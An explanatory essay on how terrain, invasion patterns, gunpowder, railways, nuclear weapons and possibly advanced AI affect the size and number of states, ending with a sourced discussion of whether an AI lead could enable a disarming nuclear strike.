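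China usually united much faster than Europe, whether only terrain or only farm productivity differed between regions. The two moved toward unity at a similar pace only when both differences were removed.

The position of mountains matters more than their total area, which answers Hoffman. China's highest ground lies mostly in the south and west, away from the North China Plain, where a state could gather enough food and soldiers to dominate the rest of China. In Europe, the Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France, and the sea cuts off Britain and Scandinavia. These regions could support states of similar strength to one another. The simulation therefore produced medium-sized European states instead of hundreds of tiny ones.

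Military technology never improves in this simulation, so guns cannot explain the difference. However, the simulation produces large states in Africa and the Americas sooner than they appeared in history. The team suggests that disease and the slow spread of maize may account for the gap.

### Invaders from one side or from several

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) looks instead at where invaders came from. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where the farmland meets the steppe. Western Europe was farther from the steppe, but it faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and Magyars and others from the east.

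The model treats a continent as a line with a possible threat at one end or both. An army loses strength with distance from its capital, and each extra unit of strength costs more than the last. In an invented example, the continent is one unit long and yields 150 units of revenue. An army's cost is the square of its strength at the capital, and its strength falls by 40 times the square of the distance. Every ruler has to stop invaders at the frontier. The example ignores what two states would spend against each other.

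| Outside threat | One empire with revenue of 150 | Two states with revenue of 75 each |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 10 at one end | Must spend 100 and survives | The state facing the threat must spend 100 and fails |
| Strength 5 at each end | Must spend 225 and fails | Each must spend 25 and survives |

An empire facing a single threat puts its capital on the dangerous frontier, and the safe regions help pay for the army. The Ming did something like this when they moved their capital north to Beijing. An empire facing threats at both ends has to keep its capital in the middle. To have a strength of 5 at each end, it needs a strength of 15 at the center, because its army loses 10 on the way.

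Ko and his co-authors then compared nomadic attacks with periods of unity in Chinese history. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade, and each additional attack per decade was associated with a rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was united. A rich, united empire might also have attracted more raids, but the researchers point out that many of the attacks were caused by drought and cold on the steppe, which did not depend on Chinese politics. Their argument adds the direction of the threat to Turchin's theory about the steppe.

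The theory explains the centuries after the fall of Rome better than the age of cannon. By 1500 the main outside threat to western Europe was the Ottoman Empire, which came from one direction. Fear of the Ottomans helped bring Austria, Bohemia and part of Hungary under one Habsburg ruler in 1526. But France, which was farther away, allied with the sultan against the Habsburgs.

### Hoffman's tournament

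Hoffman's own explanation, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), concerns what happens once a region contains several rulers of similar strength. He compares their wars to a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each must pay a fixed cost b to have an army and a tax system at all, and then decides how much military effort to buy. A unit of effort costs the stronger ruler c₁ and the weaker ruler c₂. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. The weaker one will compete only if

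P ÷ b ≥ (1 + c₂ ÷ c₁)².

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 20, so the left side is 5. If the rulers have equal costs, the right side is 4 and both compete. Each pays the fixed cost, spends another 25 on effort, and has an even chance of winning 100, for an expected gain of 5. If effort costs one ruler twice as much as it costs the other, the right side is 9, so the weaker ruler gives up and the stronger has no rival.

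A gun favors neither ruler if both can buy it on equal terms, as with the weapons that both Qin and its rivals had, but a weapon that only one ruler can use well may end the rivalry. In Europe, rulers with similar costs kept fighting, copied each other's improvements and spent heavily on guns. Hoffman thinks this steadily improved their armies and navies. Chinese emperors usually had no rival of similar size, and early guns were of limited use against nomads on horseback.

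According to McNeill, after Japan withdrew from Korea in 1598, the Chinese did not face another well-equipped infantry army in the field until the Opium War with Britain, which began in 1839. By the mid-eighteenth century, European-trained Indian infantry were defeating larger Mughal-style armies.

The tournament model explains Europe's military lead better than it explains Europe's division, because it starts with rivals who already exist. Hoffman used political history to explain why there were several, including the popes' efforts to stop any one ruler from becoming too powerful. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues say their simulation produces a divided Europe without any tournament, though the two explanations could both be true.

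### If the weapons had stayed the same

These explanations lead to different expectations about a world in which nobody developed effective siege guns.

| Explanation | China and the rest of Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of siege guns (McNeill) | Provincial lords keep their refuges, so empires are smaller or weaker | Still divided, with more independent lords |
| Land and farming (Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues) | China still tends to unite | Still divided into medium-sized states |
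| Direction of threats (Ko and colleagues) | China unites while the steppe is dangerous | Still divided while threats come from several sides |
| Tournament (Hoffman) | An emperor without equals still has little competition | Similar rivals keep fighting but gain no lead in gunnery over Asia |

Gunpowder did not create the contrast between a divided Europe and a frequently united China, which existed before cannon. By the count Ko and colleagues use, Europe had 37 states in the year 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. China had a single ruler for 1,008 of the years between 1 and 1800, including long periods under the Tang dynasty, which fell before guns existed. Gunpowder may still have helped the Mughals or the tsars hold more land than they otherwise could have.

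Siege guns could unite a region by themselves only if one ruler had them, his rivals were slow to copy them, and the existing walls were weak enough to break. Charles VII of France had all three advantages over the English garrisons in Normandy. In fourteenth-century China, the walls were too strong for the attackers' guns. In Japan, no warlord was alone in having guns, and none had rivals who were slow to copy them. Hideyoshi's success there shows that a region can unite without any of the three advantages if one side becomes large enough in other ways.

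Europe's kings also had little time to conquer with cannon before defenses improved. Charles retook Normandy, which covers roughly 30,000 square kilometers, in about a year. At that rate, a king would have needed more than eighty years to conquer the 2.5 million square kilometers of western Europe, although he might have sped up as his revenue grew. In 1500, only fifty years after Normandy fell, Florence's heavy guns broke through Pisa's old stone wall, but the Pisans had dug a ditch and piled up a bank of earth behind it, and the attack failed.

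## What did mass armies and nuclear weapons do to the size of states?

Italy and Germany each contained many small states throughout the age of cannon and fortresses, and each became one large state between 1859 and 1871. By then governments could raise much larger armies and send them to war by train. Florence had taken Pisa in 1509 by cutting off its food, but in 1860 voters in both cities approved union with the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia, which became the Kingdom of Italy a year later.

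### Railways and armies of millions

Before railways, an army's size depended on how much food it could find. Wagons brought only part of what soldiers and horses ate, so armies took the rest from nearby farms. An army of several hundred thousand soon emptied any district where it stopped. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that railways removed this limit by carrying food, ammunition and fresh troops from home, while the telegraph let commanders control such large forces.

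The figures cover thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below include only years in which a great power was at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries wartime forces grew, but their share of the population hardly changed. The share doubled in the twentieth century, mainly because of the two world wars.

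Onorato and colleagues compared the size of military forces before and after three dates. They found no significant change after the French Revolution of 1789. After 1859, when France moved troops by train to fight Austria in northern Italy, wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles were becoming practical, forces shrank by about 1.2 million.

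Most of the jump in troop numbers after 1859 disappeared when the calculation included the length of each country's railways, as we would expect if railways caused it. Each extra 1,000 kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy.

The date of the jump is less certain. When Onorato and colleagues searched Britain's figures for turning points without choosing the years in advance, they found 1914 and 1954. The world wars therefore probably explain much of the estimate for 1859, although the link between railway track and troop numbers mostly holds when they exclude both wars.

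Onorato and colleagues doubt that governments built more railways because they wanted large armies, since states facing military threats tended to take over their railways but not to lay more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which did not need trains to reach the enemy. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of sailors grew by a little over 150 percent and the number of soldiers by 1,231 percent. But Britain also fought far more on land in the First World War than in the Napoleonic Wars, which would have enlarged its army with or without trains.

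Once wars were fought with mass armies, small, rich states could no longer make up for their small populations by hiring foreign soldiers. In the seventeenth century, Sweden and the Dutch Republic had hired enough foreigners to field armies as large as those of much more populous countries. No treasury could hire millions of men, so governments conscripted their own citizens. If two states each put 10 percent of their people in uniform, a state of 40 million has an army of 4 million and a state of 2 million has an army of 200,000. In the model that Chu and colleagues applied to Qin, this corresponds to a rise in φ, which measures how strongly numbers translate into territory. Railways also reduced the loss of military strength with distance, at least as far as the tracks ran.

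### Did nationalism create the mass army?

Many scholars trace mass armies to nationalism instead. In 1793 the French revolutionary government declared that the whole nation had to help defend the country and began conscripting young men. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, about twice its previous peak, reached in 1747. But these soldiers made up only 2.7 percent of the population, and the share fell to 1.4 percent within three years. Napoleon let richer men pay for substitutes, and *Drafting the Great Army* describes draft dodging as an obstacle to his plans. His forces reached about 800,000 in 1812. In 1918 France had more than 5 million men under arms, over 15 percent of its population.

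Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a proxy for nationalism across countries, because states spread national loyalty largely through schools. Higher literacy was not associated with larger armies overall, but it was in countries with extensive railways. This suggests that nationalism made people willing to serve in numbers that only railways could support. Literacy is a rough measure, though, and governments may have paid for schools partly to get better soldiers.

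Nationalism had a clearer effect on borders. After railways helped France and Piedmont-Sardinia defeat Austria in 1859, the rulers of Tuscany, Modena and Parma fled, and their subjects voted to join Piedmont-Sardinia. In May 1860 Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily with about a thousand volunteers, many of them carrying obsolete muskets. The Kingdom of the Two Sicilies had about nine million people and a far larger army, but Garibaldi entered Naples four months later. He won because so many of the king's subjects and officers would not fight for their king, not because of railways.

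Railways and conscription mattered more in Germany, which still had 39 states after the peace of 1815. In 1866 Prussia brought its army to the Austrian frontier on five railway lines, while Austria had only one, and won the war in seven weeks. It then annexed Hanover, Frankfurt, Hesse-Kassel and Nassau, the territory whose medieval divisions Abramson traced. Bavaria and the other southern states, which had fought on Austria's side, signed alliances with Prussia, fought beside it against France in 1870, and joined the new German Empire by treaty.

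The southern German states had reasons to join Prussia besides its larger army. Most German states had belonged to a Prussian-led customs union since the 1830s, and many of their people wanted a national state. Bavaria also got good terms, keeping its king and control of its own troops in peacetime. But the war of 1866 had shown its government that Bavaria could not defend itself alone.

National feeling also broke up large states. Austria-Hungary had conscripts and railways too, yet it split along roughly national lines in 1918. Its army had armed and trained men from every nationality in the empire, and many units stopped obeying orders in the last weeks of the war. Mass armies raised the minimum size a state needed to survive, but they could also lower the maximum size where conscripts felt little loyalty to the state.

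### Colonial empires needed few soldiers

By Hoffman's count, Europeans had conquered 84 percent of the world's land by 1914, mostly with small forces and many local recruits. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 killed some 10,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. The army had machine guns and modern artillery, and engineers had built a railway across the desert to supply it. Steamboats and quinine, a drug against malaria, had already helped Europeans reach the interior of Africa.

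Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, bought modern rifles and artillery from Europe and assembled perhaps 100,000 men. They destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years. Italy conquered it in 1936 with aircraft and poison gas, neither of which Ethiopia could match. In both cases, the outcome depended more on how far one side monopolized its weapons than on whether those weapons favored attack.

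### What people expected after Hiroshima

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the novelist George Orwell argued that expensive or complicated weapons favor despots and strong states, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He wrote that rifles had helped Boers, Moroccans and Ethiopians fight for their independence, but that later weapons had favored industrial countries. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945.

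Only three or four countries had the industry to build an atomic bomb, so Orwell expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world, tacitly agree not to bomb each other, and threaten only people who could not retaliate. If anyone could have made a bomb cheaply, he thought, the difference between great and small states would have vanished.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after the bombing of Hiroshima. He thought an international authority should control all uranium, atomic bombs and bomb factories, and have enough soldiers to protect them. He doubted that the United States or the Soviet Union would agree, so he also described a less desirable possibility. While only the Americans had the bomb, they could force other countries to disarm or join them in a close alliance, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary. He did not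 expect them to do this either.

Russell thought atomic bombs could lead to one world government. But if both sides used them in a future war, he wrote, large cities and governments would disappear, leaving small, independent farming communities that could not build bombs themselves.

Albert Einstein wanted the United States to offer the secret of the bomb to a world government, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. He reasoned that war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign states existed. In a 1947 passage quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he said no member should be allowed to secede and admitted that this created a risk of civil war. He still thought a world government was certain to come, if necessary through the victor of another world war.

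In 1946 the United States proposed a limited version of the idea, an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections and controls while the Americans kept their bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau both concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could explain how to create one against the wishes of the American and Soviet governments.

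### Herz and the broken shell

The political scientist John Herz asked whether nuclear weapons had destroyed the reason for having separate states. Herz (1957), in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, drew on the philosopher Leibniz, who held that a sovereign state needed territory it could defend, and therefore a certain minimum size. According to Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, Herz compared a state's military defenses to a "hard shell" that kept outsiders from interfering with the people inside. In this account, blockades, propaganda and bombers had already cracked the shell, and nuclear weapons bypassed it. If he was right, no state of any size could defend its territory as Leibniz had required.

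Herz also noticed that international organizations had stopped asking whether small states could defend themselves. The League of Nations had rejected Liechtenstein, which covers 160 square kilometers, partly because it could not defend itself. The United Nations hardly considered the question, and it admitted Liechtenstein in 1990.

Herz (1968) returned to the subject in *The Territorial State Revisited* and thought his earlier view had been rash. Stirk reports that Herz now saw signs of a "new territoriality," in part because intercontinental missiles had reduced the superpowers' need for bases in other countries. But Herz was not confident that this would last. He described many of the new states of the 1960s as artificial and unable to survive on their own, and he thought the alternative to a revival of the territorial state was chaos, not world government.

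### The number of states rose instead

| Year | Members of the United Nations |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 |
| 1960 | 99 |
| 1970 | 127 |
| 1980 | 154 |
| 1990 | 159 |
| 2000 | 189 |
| 2011 | 193 |

UN membership has stayed at 193 since South Sudan joined in 2011. Membership figures exaggerate the growth in the number of states, because several independent countries, including Sweden and Switzerland, were not founding members. Ukraine and Belarus were founding members, although both belonged to the Soviet Union. Alesina, Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg counted 74 independent countries in 1946 and 192 in 1995, about 2.6 times as many. Eighty-seven of the 192 had fewer than five million people.

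No world state appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* says that one has arguably never existed.

Most of the new states came from the European colonial empires and, after 1990, the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Nuclear weapons did not help the center keep its provinces in either case, because a government can't use them on a rebellious province without destroying what it wants to keep. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and gave up Algeria two years later, after a long war against guerrillas with light weapons. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it dissolved in 1991.

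Orwell correctly predicted that the nuclear powers would avoid attacking each other directly and that a long cold war would follow. But he wrongly expected the most expensive weapon to decide who would rule every territory. His remarks about rifles fit the Algerian war much better than his forecast about the bomb does.

### How a state can deter an attack it cannot stop

Before 1945, a country could survive an air attack without shooting down every bomber. An essay reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that advances in radar and anti-aircraft shells had roughly offset the advantages of faster planes. The strategist Bernard Brodie pointed out in 1946 that stopping most attackers was no longer enough against atomic bombs. On August 28, 1944, British defenses shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs approaching London. If the other four had carried atomic warheads, they could have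 destroyed much of the city.

Jervis nevertheless wrote in 1978 that nuclear weapons had produced "the equivalent of the primacy of defence." He agreed that a country could not block a nuclear attack. But if it had a *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate, an enemy could not expect to gain from conquering it. Nuclear weapons therefore protect states from conquest, as fortresses did, but through the threat of disastrous retaliation.

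An attacker's size matters less when its target has nuclear weapons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a large state would gain 100 units by taking over a small neighbor and lose 30 in an ordinary war of conquest. The neighbor has a few nuclear weapons, which could do 5,000 units of damage. Conquest is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 70 divided by 5,000, or 1.4 percent. If the large state improves its army until it would lose only 15 units in the war, the limit rises to just 1.7 percent.

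A defender with conventional forces has to spend more when its enemy does, but one with nuclear weapons mainly needs enough of them to survive an attack so that it can strike back. That may cost the same whether its enemy has one million soldiers or two. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded in 1981 that even a small nuclear force could deter a great power, because no attacker could be sure of destroying every weapon. This ability to strike back, called a secure second strike, greatly lowers the minimum viable size for any state that can afford it.

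North Korea has about 26 million people and an economy far smaller than South Korea's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. Israel, with about ten million people, had an estimated 90, though it has never officially confirmed having any. North Korea's survival does not prove that its nuclear weapons protect it, because it had already survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, with Chinese help and artillery close to Seoul.

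### The limits of nuclear protection

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Any other state would need money, engineers, missiles or aircraft to deliver the bombs, and time to build the bombs without an enemy interfering. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Trying to build a bomb may therefore put a state in more danger for several years than if it had never started.

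Many small states rely on a nuclear-armed patron instead. NATO has 32 members, and only the United States, Britain and France have nuclear weapons. This protection costs much less than an arsenal, but the ally has to believe that the patron would risk its cities to defend it. The patron may also want bases and influence in return. The French and Spanish garrisons in Italian citadels put minor princes in a similar position, although NATO's members joined voluntarily and can leave.

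Nuclear weapons also do little to stop smaller attacks, because a threat to destroy cities over a border post is hard to believe. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory in 1973, when Israel probably had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear bombs, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and fought India at Kargil. Each attacker had limited aims and probably expected the fighting to stay limited.

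The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute the assumption that nuclear forces will survive a surprise attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they estimated that the chance of an American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened missile silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent. Two such warheads aimed at the same silo would have about a 96 percent chance of destroying it if their failures were independent. Lieber and Press argued that better guidance and sensors had made nuclear forces more vulnerable, and AI might make them more so.

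| Number of silos | Chance that two warheads per silo destroy them all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 66% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 200 | Less than 0.1% |

With the 1985 figure, the attacker would have had almost no chance of destroying even ten silos. Small arsenals, which are the ones that matter for Waltz's argument about weak states, have therefore lost the most protection. Mobile missiles and submarines are harder to find, but they cost more, and Lieber and Press think better sensors threaten mobile missiles too.

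Even an attacker facing only ten silos has about a one-in-three chance of suffering retaliation, far above the 1.4 percent limit in the earlier example. That risk should deter a leader considering a war of conquest, but it might not deter one who believes the other side is about to launch its missiles anyway.

### Why states without nuclear weapons survived

Nuclear deterrence cannot directly explain why most small states still exist, since most have neither nuclear weapons nor a formal ally that has them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues in *State Death* (2007) that a norm against conquest protects them. She found that 66 of the 207 states that existed since 1816 had disappeared, 50 of them through violence. Violent state deaths became rare after 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an international coalition expelled the Iraqi army within seven months.

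Mark Zacher reached a similar conclusion in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). About 80 percent of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 percent between 1946 and 2000. He attributed the decline to the memory of two world wars, treaties that forbade conquest, and growing doubts about whether it was worthwhile.

Dan Altman (2020) used a more complete list of attempted conquests and found a smaller change. Attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained common. Attackers had become more likely to take a small area and hope to avoid a war. A norm that protects only whole states could keep the number of countries high even while their borders change.

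The norm against conquest and nuclear weapons both date from about 1945, which makes their effects hard to separate. Africa is a useful comparison because its governments had little to fear from each other's nuclear weapons. Only South Africa has had any, and it later dismantled the six bombs it built. In 1964 African leaders agreed to respect the borders they had inherited from the colonial powers, and those borders have hardly changed since, although many of the states could not control all their own territory. Eritrea and South Sudan became independent by separation rather than conquest. This record supports an explanation based on norms and outside recognition, but weak armies and poor roads also made conquest difficult.

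The norm against conquest has also depended on powerful states to enforce it. The United States organized the coalition that freed Kuwait, whose oil mattered to the coalition's members. No comparable coalition formed when Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 or when Morocco took over most of Western Sahara. East Timor became independent in 2002, after a guerrilla war, a referendum and intervention by foreign troops.

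Open trade is another explanation for the growing number of states. Alesina and Spolaore argue that a small country can prosper if its firms can sell abroad, so independence does less harm to its economy. Singapore and the Baltic states fit this account. But much of the increase came around 1960, when many new governments, including Ghana's, restricted trade immediately or soon afterwards. Open trade is therefore a better explanation for why some small states became rich than for why so many colonies became independent.

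Decolonization had more direct causes. The Second World War had impoverished Britain, France and the Netherlands, colonial subjects had organized nationalist movements, and both superpowers often opposed the old empires. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, American financial pressure helped force them out. None of these causes depended on defense gaining a new general advantage over attack, although cheap rifles and mines did make it much more expensive to hold colonies that resisted.

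### What Russia's war on Ukraine adds

Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union dissolved, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine gave the weapons up, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Many people concluded that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, but to use them as a deterrent it would have had to gain control of them and pay to maintain them while both Russia and the United States objected.

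Russia's nuclear weapons probably protected its invasion of Ukraine from the kind of coalition that freed Kuwait. NATO governments sent Ukraine weapons and money but refused to send troops to fight, largely because they feared a nuclear war. A secure second-strike force can therefore help a large state attack a smaller one that has no nuclear weapons. Jervis's comparison with strong defenses applies best when both sides have such forces.

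But Russia's nuclear weapons did not make Ukraine surrender or keep the fighting out of Russia. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged bombers in Russia's nuclear forces. By the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, including the roughly 7 percent it had held before 2022. Cheap drones had made it dangerous for either side to gather troops and vehicles near the front. Ukraine depended on foreign money and equipment, so its survival does not show that a country of its size could have held out alone.

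Russia's invasion of Ukraine weakened the norm against conquest but did not end it. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to reject Russia's claim to have annexed four Ukrainian regions, but Russia ignored the vote. In *The Return of Conquest?*, published that year, Fazal warned that a Russian success could encourage other governments to take land by force. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed outside military alliances throughout the Cold War, joined NATO rather than rely on the norm.

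### Deudney's case for shared restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts Herz's point that no state can now protect its people by its own strength. On this view, growing does not solve the problem, since the largest states are as exposed to nuclear missiles as the smallest. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms*, he explains that early writers in this tradition wanted a world state, while more recent ones want deep arms control and the abolition of nuclear weapons. He adds that a major nuclear war now appears more damaging to the planet's ecosystems than people once thought, and that the world came closer to one than defenders of deterrence believed.

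Deudney does not want one government to hold all the nuclear weapons, because nobody could restrain it if it became tyrannical. According to Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Deudney instead favors a liberal order in which states restrain each other through strong arms control institutions and a balance of power. Craig compares this with the view that only a world state with real authority can prevent nuclear war.

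Defenders of deterrence can answer that no nuclear war has happened since 1945 and that nuclear weapons helped prevent one between the superpowers. But even if the risk were 1 percent a year, there would be about a 45 percent chance of eighty years without a nuclear war, so this record cannot show that the risk is low. The weakness of Deudney's alternative is that governments can abandon their restraints. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

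## Could AI let one state overpower the others?

Nuclear deterrence holds only while no state can destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launches them. Some writers on artificial intelligence think a sufficiently advanced system could give its owner this ability, along with better weapons of every other kind. They call a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). If a state had such a lead, no other state could survive without its consent, and only the cost of ruling would limit how much territory it could hold.

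### From a lead in AI to a lead in power

Most versions of the argument concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people can. Software is cheap to copy, so a government with such a system could put huge numbers of copies to work on research, including research on better AI. Its lead might then widen, even if rivals copied its early discoveries. The government could turn that lead into power in several ways:

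1. Automated engineers could design missiles, drones and sensors faster than rivals could develop defenses against them.
2. Automated offices and factories could make the economy grow so fast that the leader outspent every rival.
3. AI could find flaws in rivals' software and use them to shut down power grids, radar or military communications.
4. Better sensors could reveal where rivals keep their nuclear weapons, and better missiles and interceptors could destroy them.

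Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in AI could be enough to eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly suggested that a great power developing AI far beyond human ability could gain an opportunity for a disarming strike. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats the second argument as an example of the hype about military AI.

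If two states start with equal economies, and automation lets one grow by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first economy will be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. Before 1945, a lead of that size would have let the richer state conquer almost any neighbor that had no allies.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that wealth is enough against a nuclear-armed state. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but still have little success in making it act against its wishes. At the growth rates in the example, the faster economy would need about thirty years to gain a thousandfold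 lead.

The Institute for Law & AI argues in a commentary that the winner of the race to build AGI will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives. If AGI undermines deterrence, the danger is, in its view, grave whoever wins, because threatened governments will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, objects that people in this debate often credit AGI with any ability that the laws of physics allow. For any proposed defense, someone can imagine an AGI that defeats it, including by mind control. Such arguments cannot guide policy, so Fearon asks what even a superhuman system would struggle to do.

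A state that couldn't overcome nuclear deterrence could still expand a great deal, because most states have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. A lead in conventional weapons might be enough to defeat them, as it was for Azerbaijan, which used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But Fearon guesses that AGI would favor defenders in ground war once several states had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous.

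### What a disarming strike would have to destroy

A splendid first strike is strategists' term for a surprise attack that destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Pimpale (2026) thinks AI could make one possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it would remain extremely difficult. Both sides agree that the attacker would have to deal with silos, mobile launchers and submarines almost simultaneously.

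Silos do not move, so the attacker knows where they are. But a government can empty them by launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before anything has landed. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that a submarine close to the target could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, leaving much less time to decide.

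Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud. The attacker has to know where each truck will be when a warhead arrives. If a truck can drive at 60 kilometers an hour and the attacker last saw it 30 minutes before the explosion, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometers, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. Cutting the delay to ten minutes reduces the area to about 310 square kilometers, which far fewer warheads could cover.

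AI is well suited to this search because American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than human analysts can study. But the defender has simple ways to counter it. Driving a truck twice as fast quadruples the area it could be hiding in. The defender can also build decoy trucks, hang netting over long stretches of road or, in a crisis, shoot down the satellites.

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, distorts sound and is full of other noise. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so destroying all but one would achieve very little.

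Pimpale suggests finding submarines from space. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake that satellite radar can detect, and in clear weather some lasers could detect even a stationary submarine as deep as about 200 meters. Underwater drones would have to follow each submarine, because satellites would detect it only intermittently. Winter-Levy objects that most such drones have little endurance, that an attacker would need enormous numbers, and that many would have to operate in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

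The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. Those submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 meters underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt such systems, but he expects it to delay retaliation more than prevent it. Fearon recommends cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly.

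Some governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

Missile defense would have to stop whatever survived. Interceptors would have half an hour or less to hit warheads traveling through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. The warheads would be surrounded by decoys built to look the same to radar and heat sensors. Machine learning could help tell them apart, but rivals have a strong incentive to hide or falsify the test data it would learn from. Rivals can also avoid missile defense. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate government could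 smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities.

### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that cost has protected nuclear deterrence more than physics has. He uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side pays for an additional weapon with what the other side pays to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 for every $1 its rival spends, so the rival can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the rival would spend $10 for every $1 the defender spends.

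He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, while a lagging rival's costs stay the same. The leader could then build several huge projects at once, including fleets of radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He concludes that such a state "could credibly threaten to win just about any war," even if it never used its nuclear weapons.

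His numbers support a weaker conclusion. A tenfold cut would reduce the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

His own evidence also gives little support for a tenfold cut. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration take 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still pay the other 31 to 51 percent, mostly for production, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds or more.

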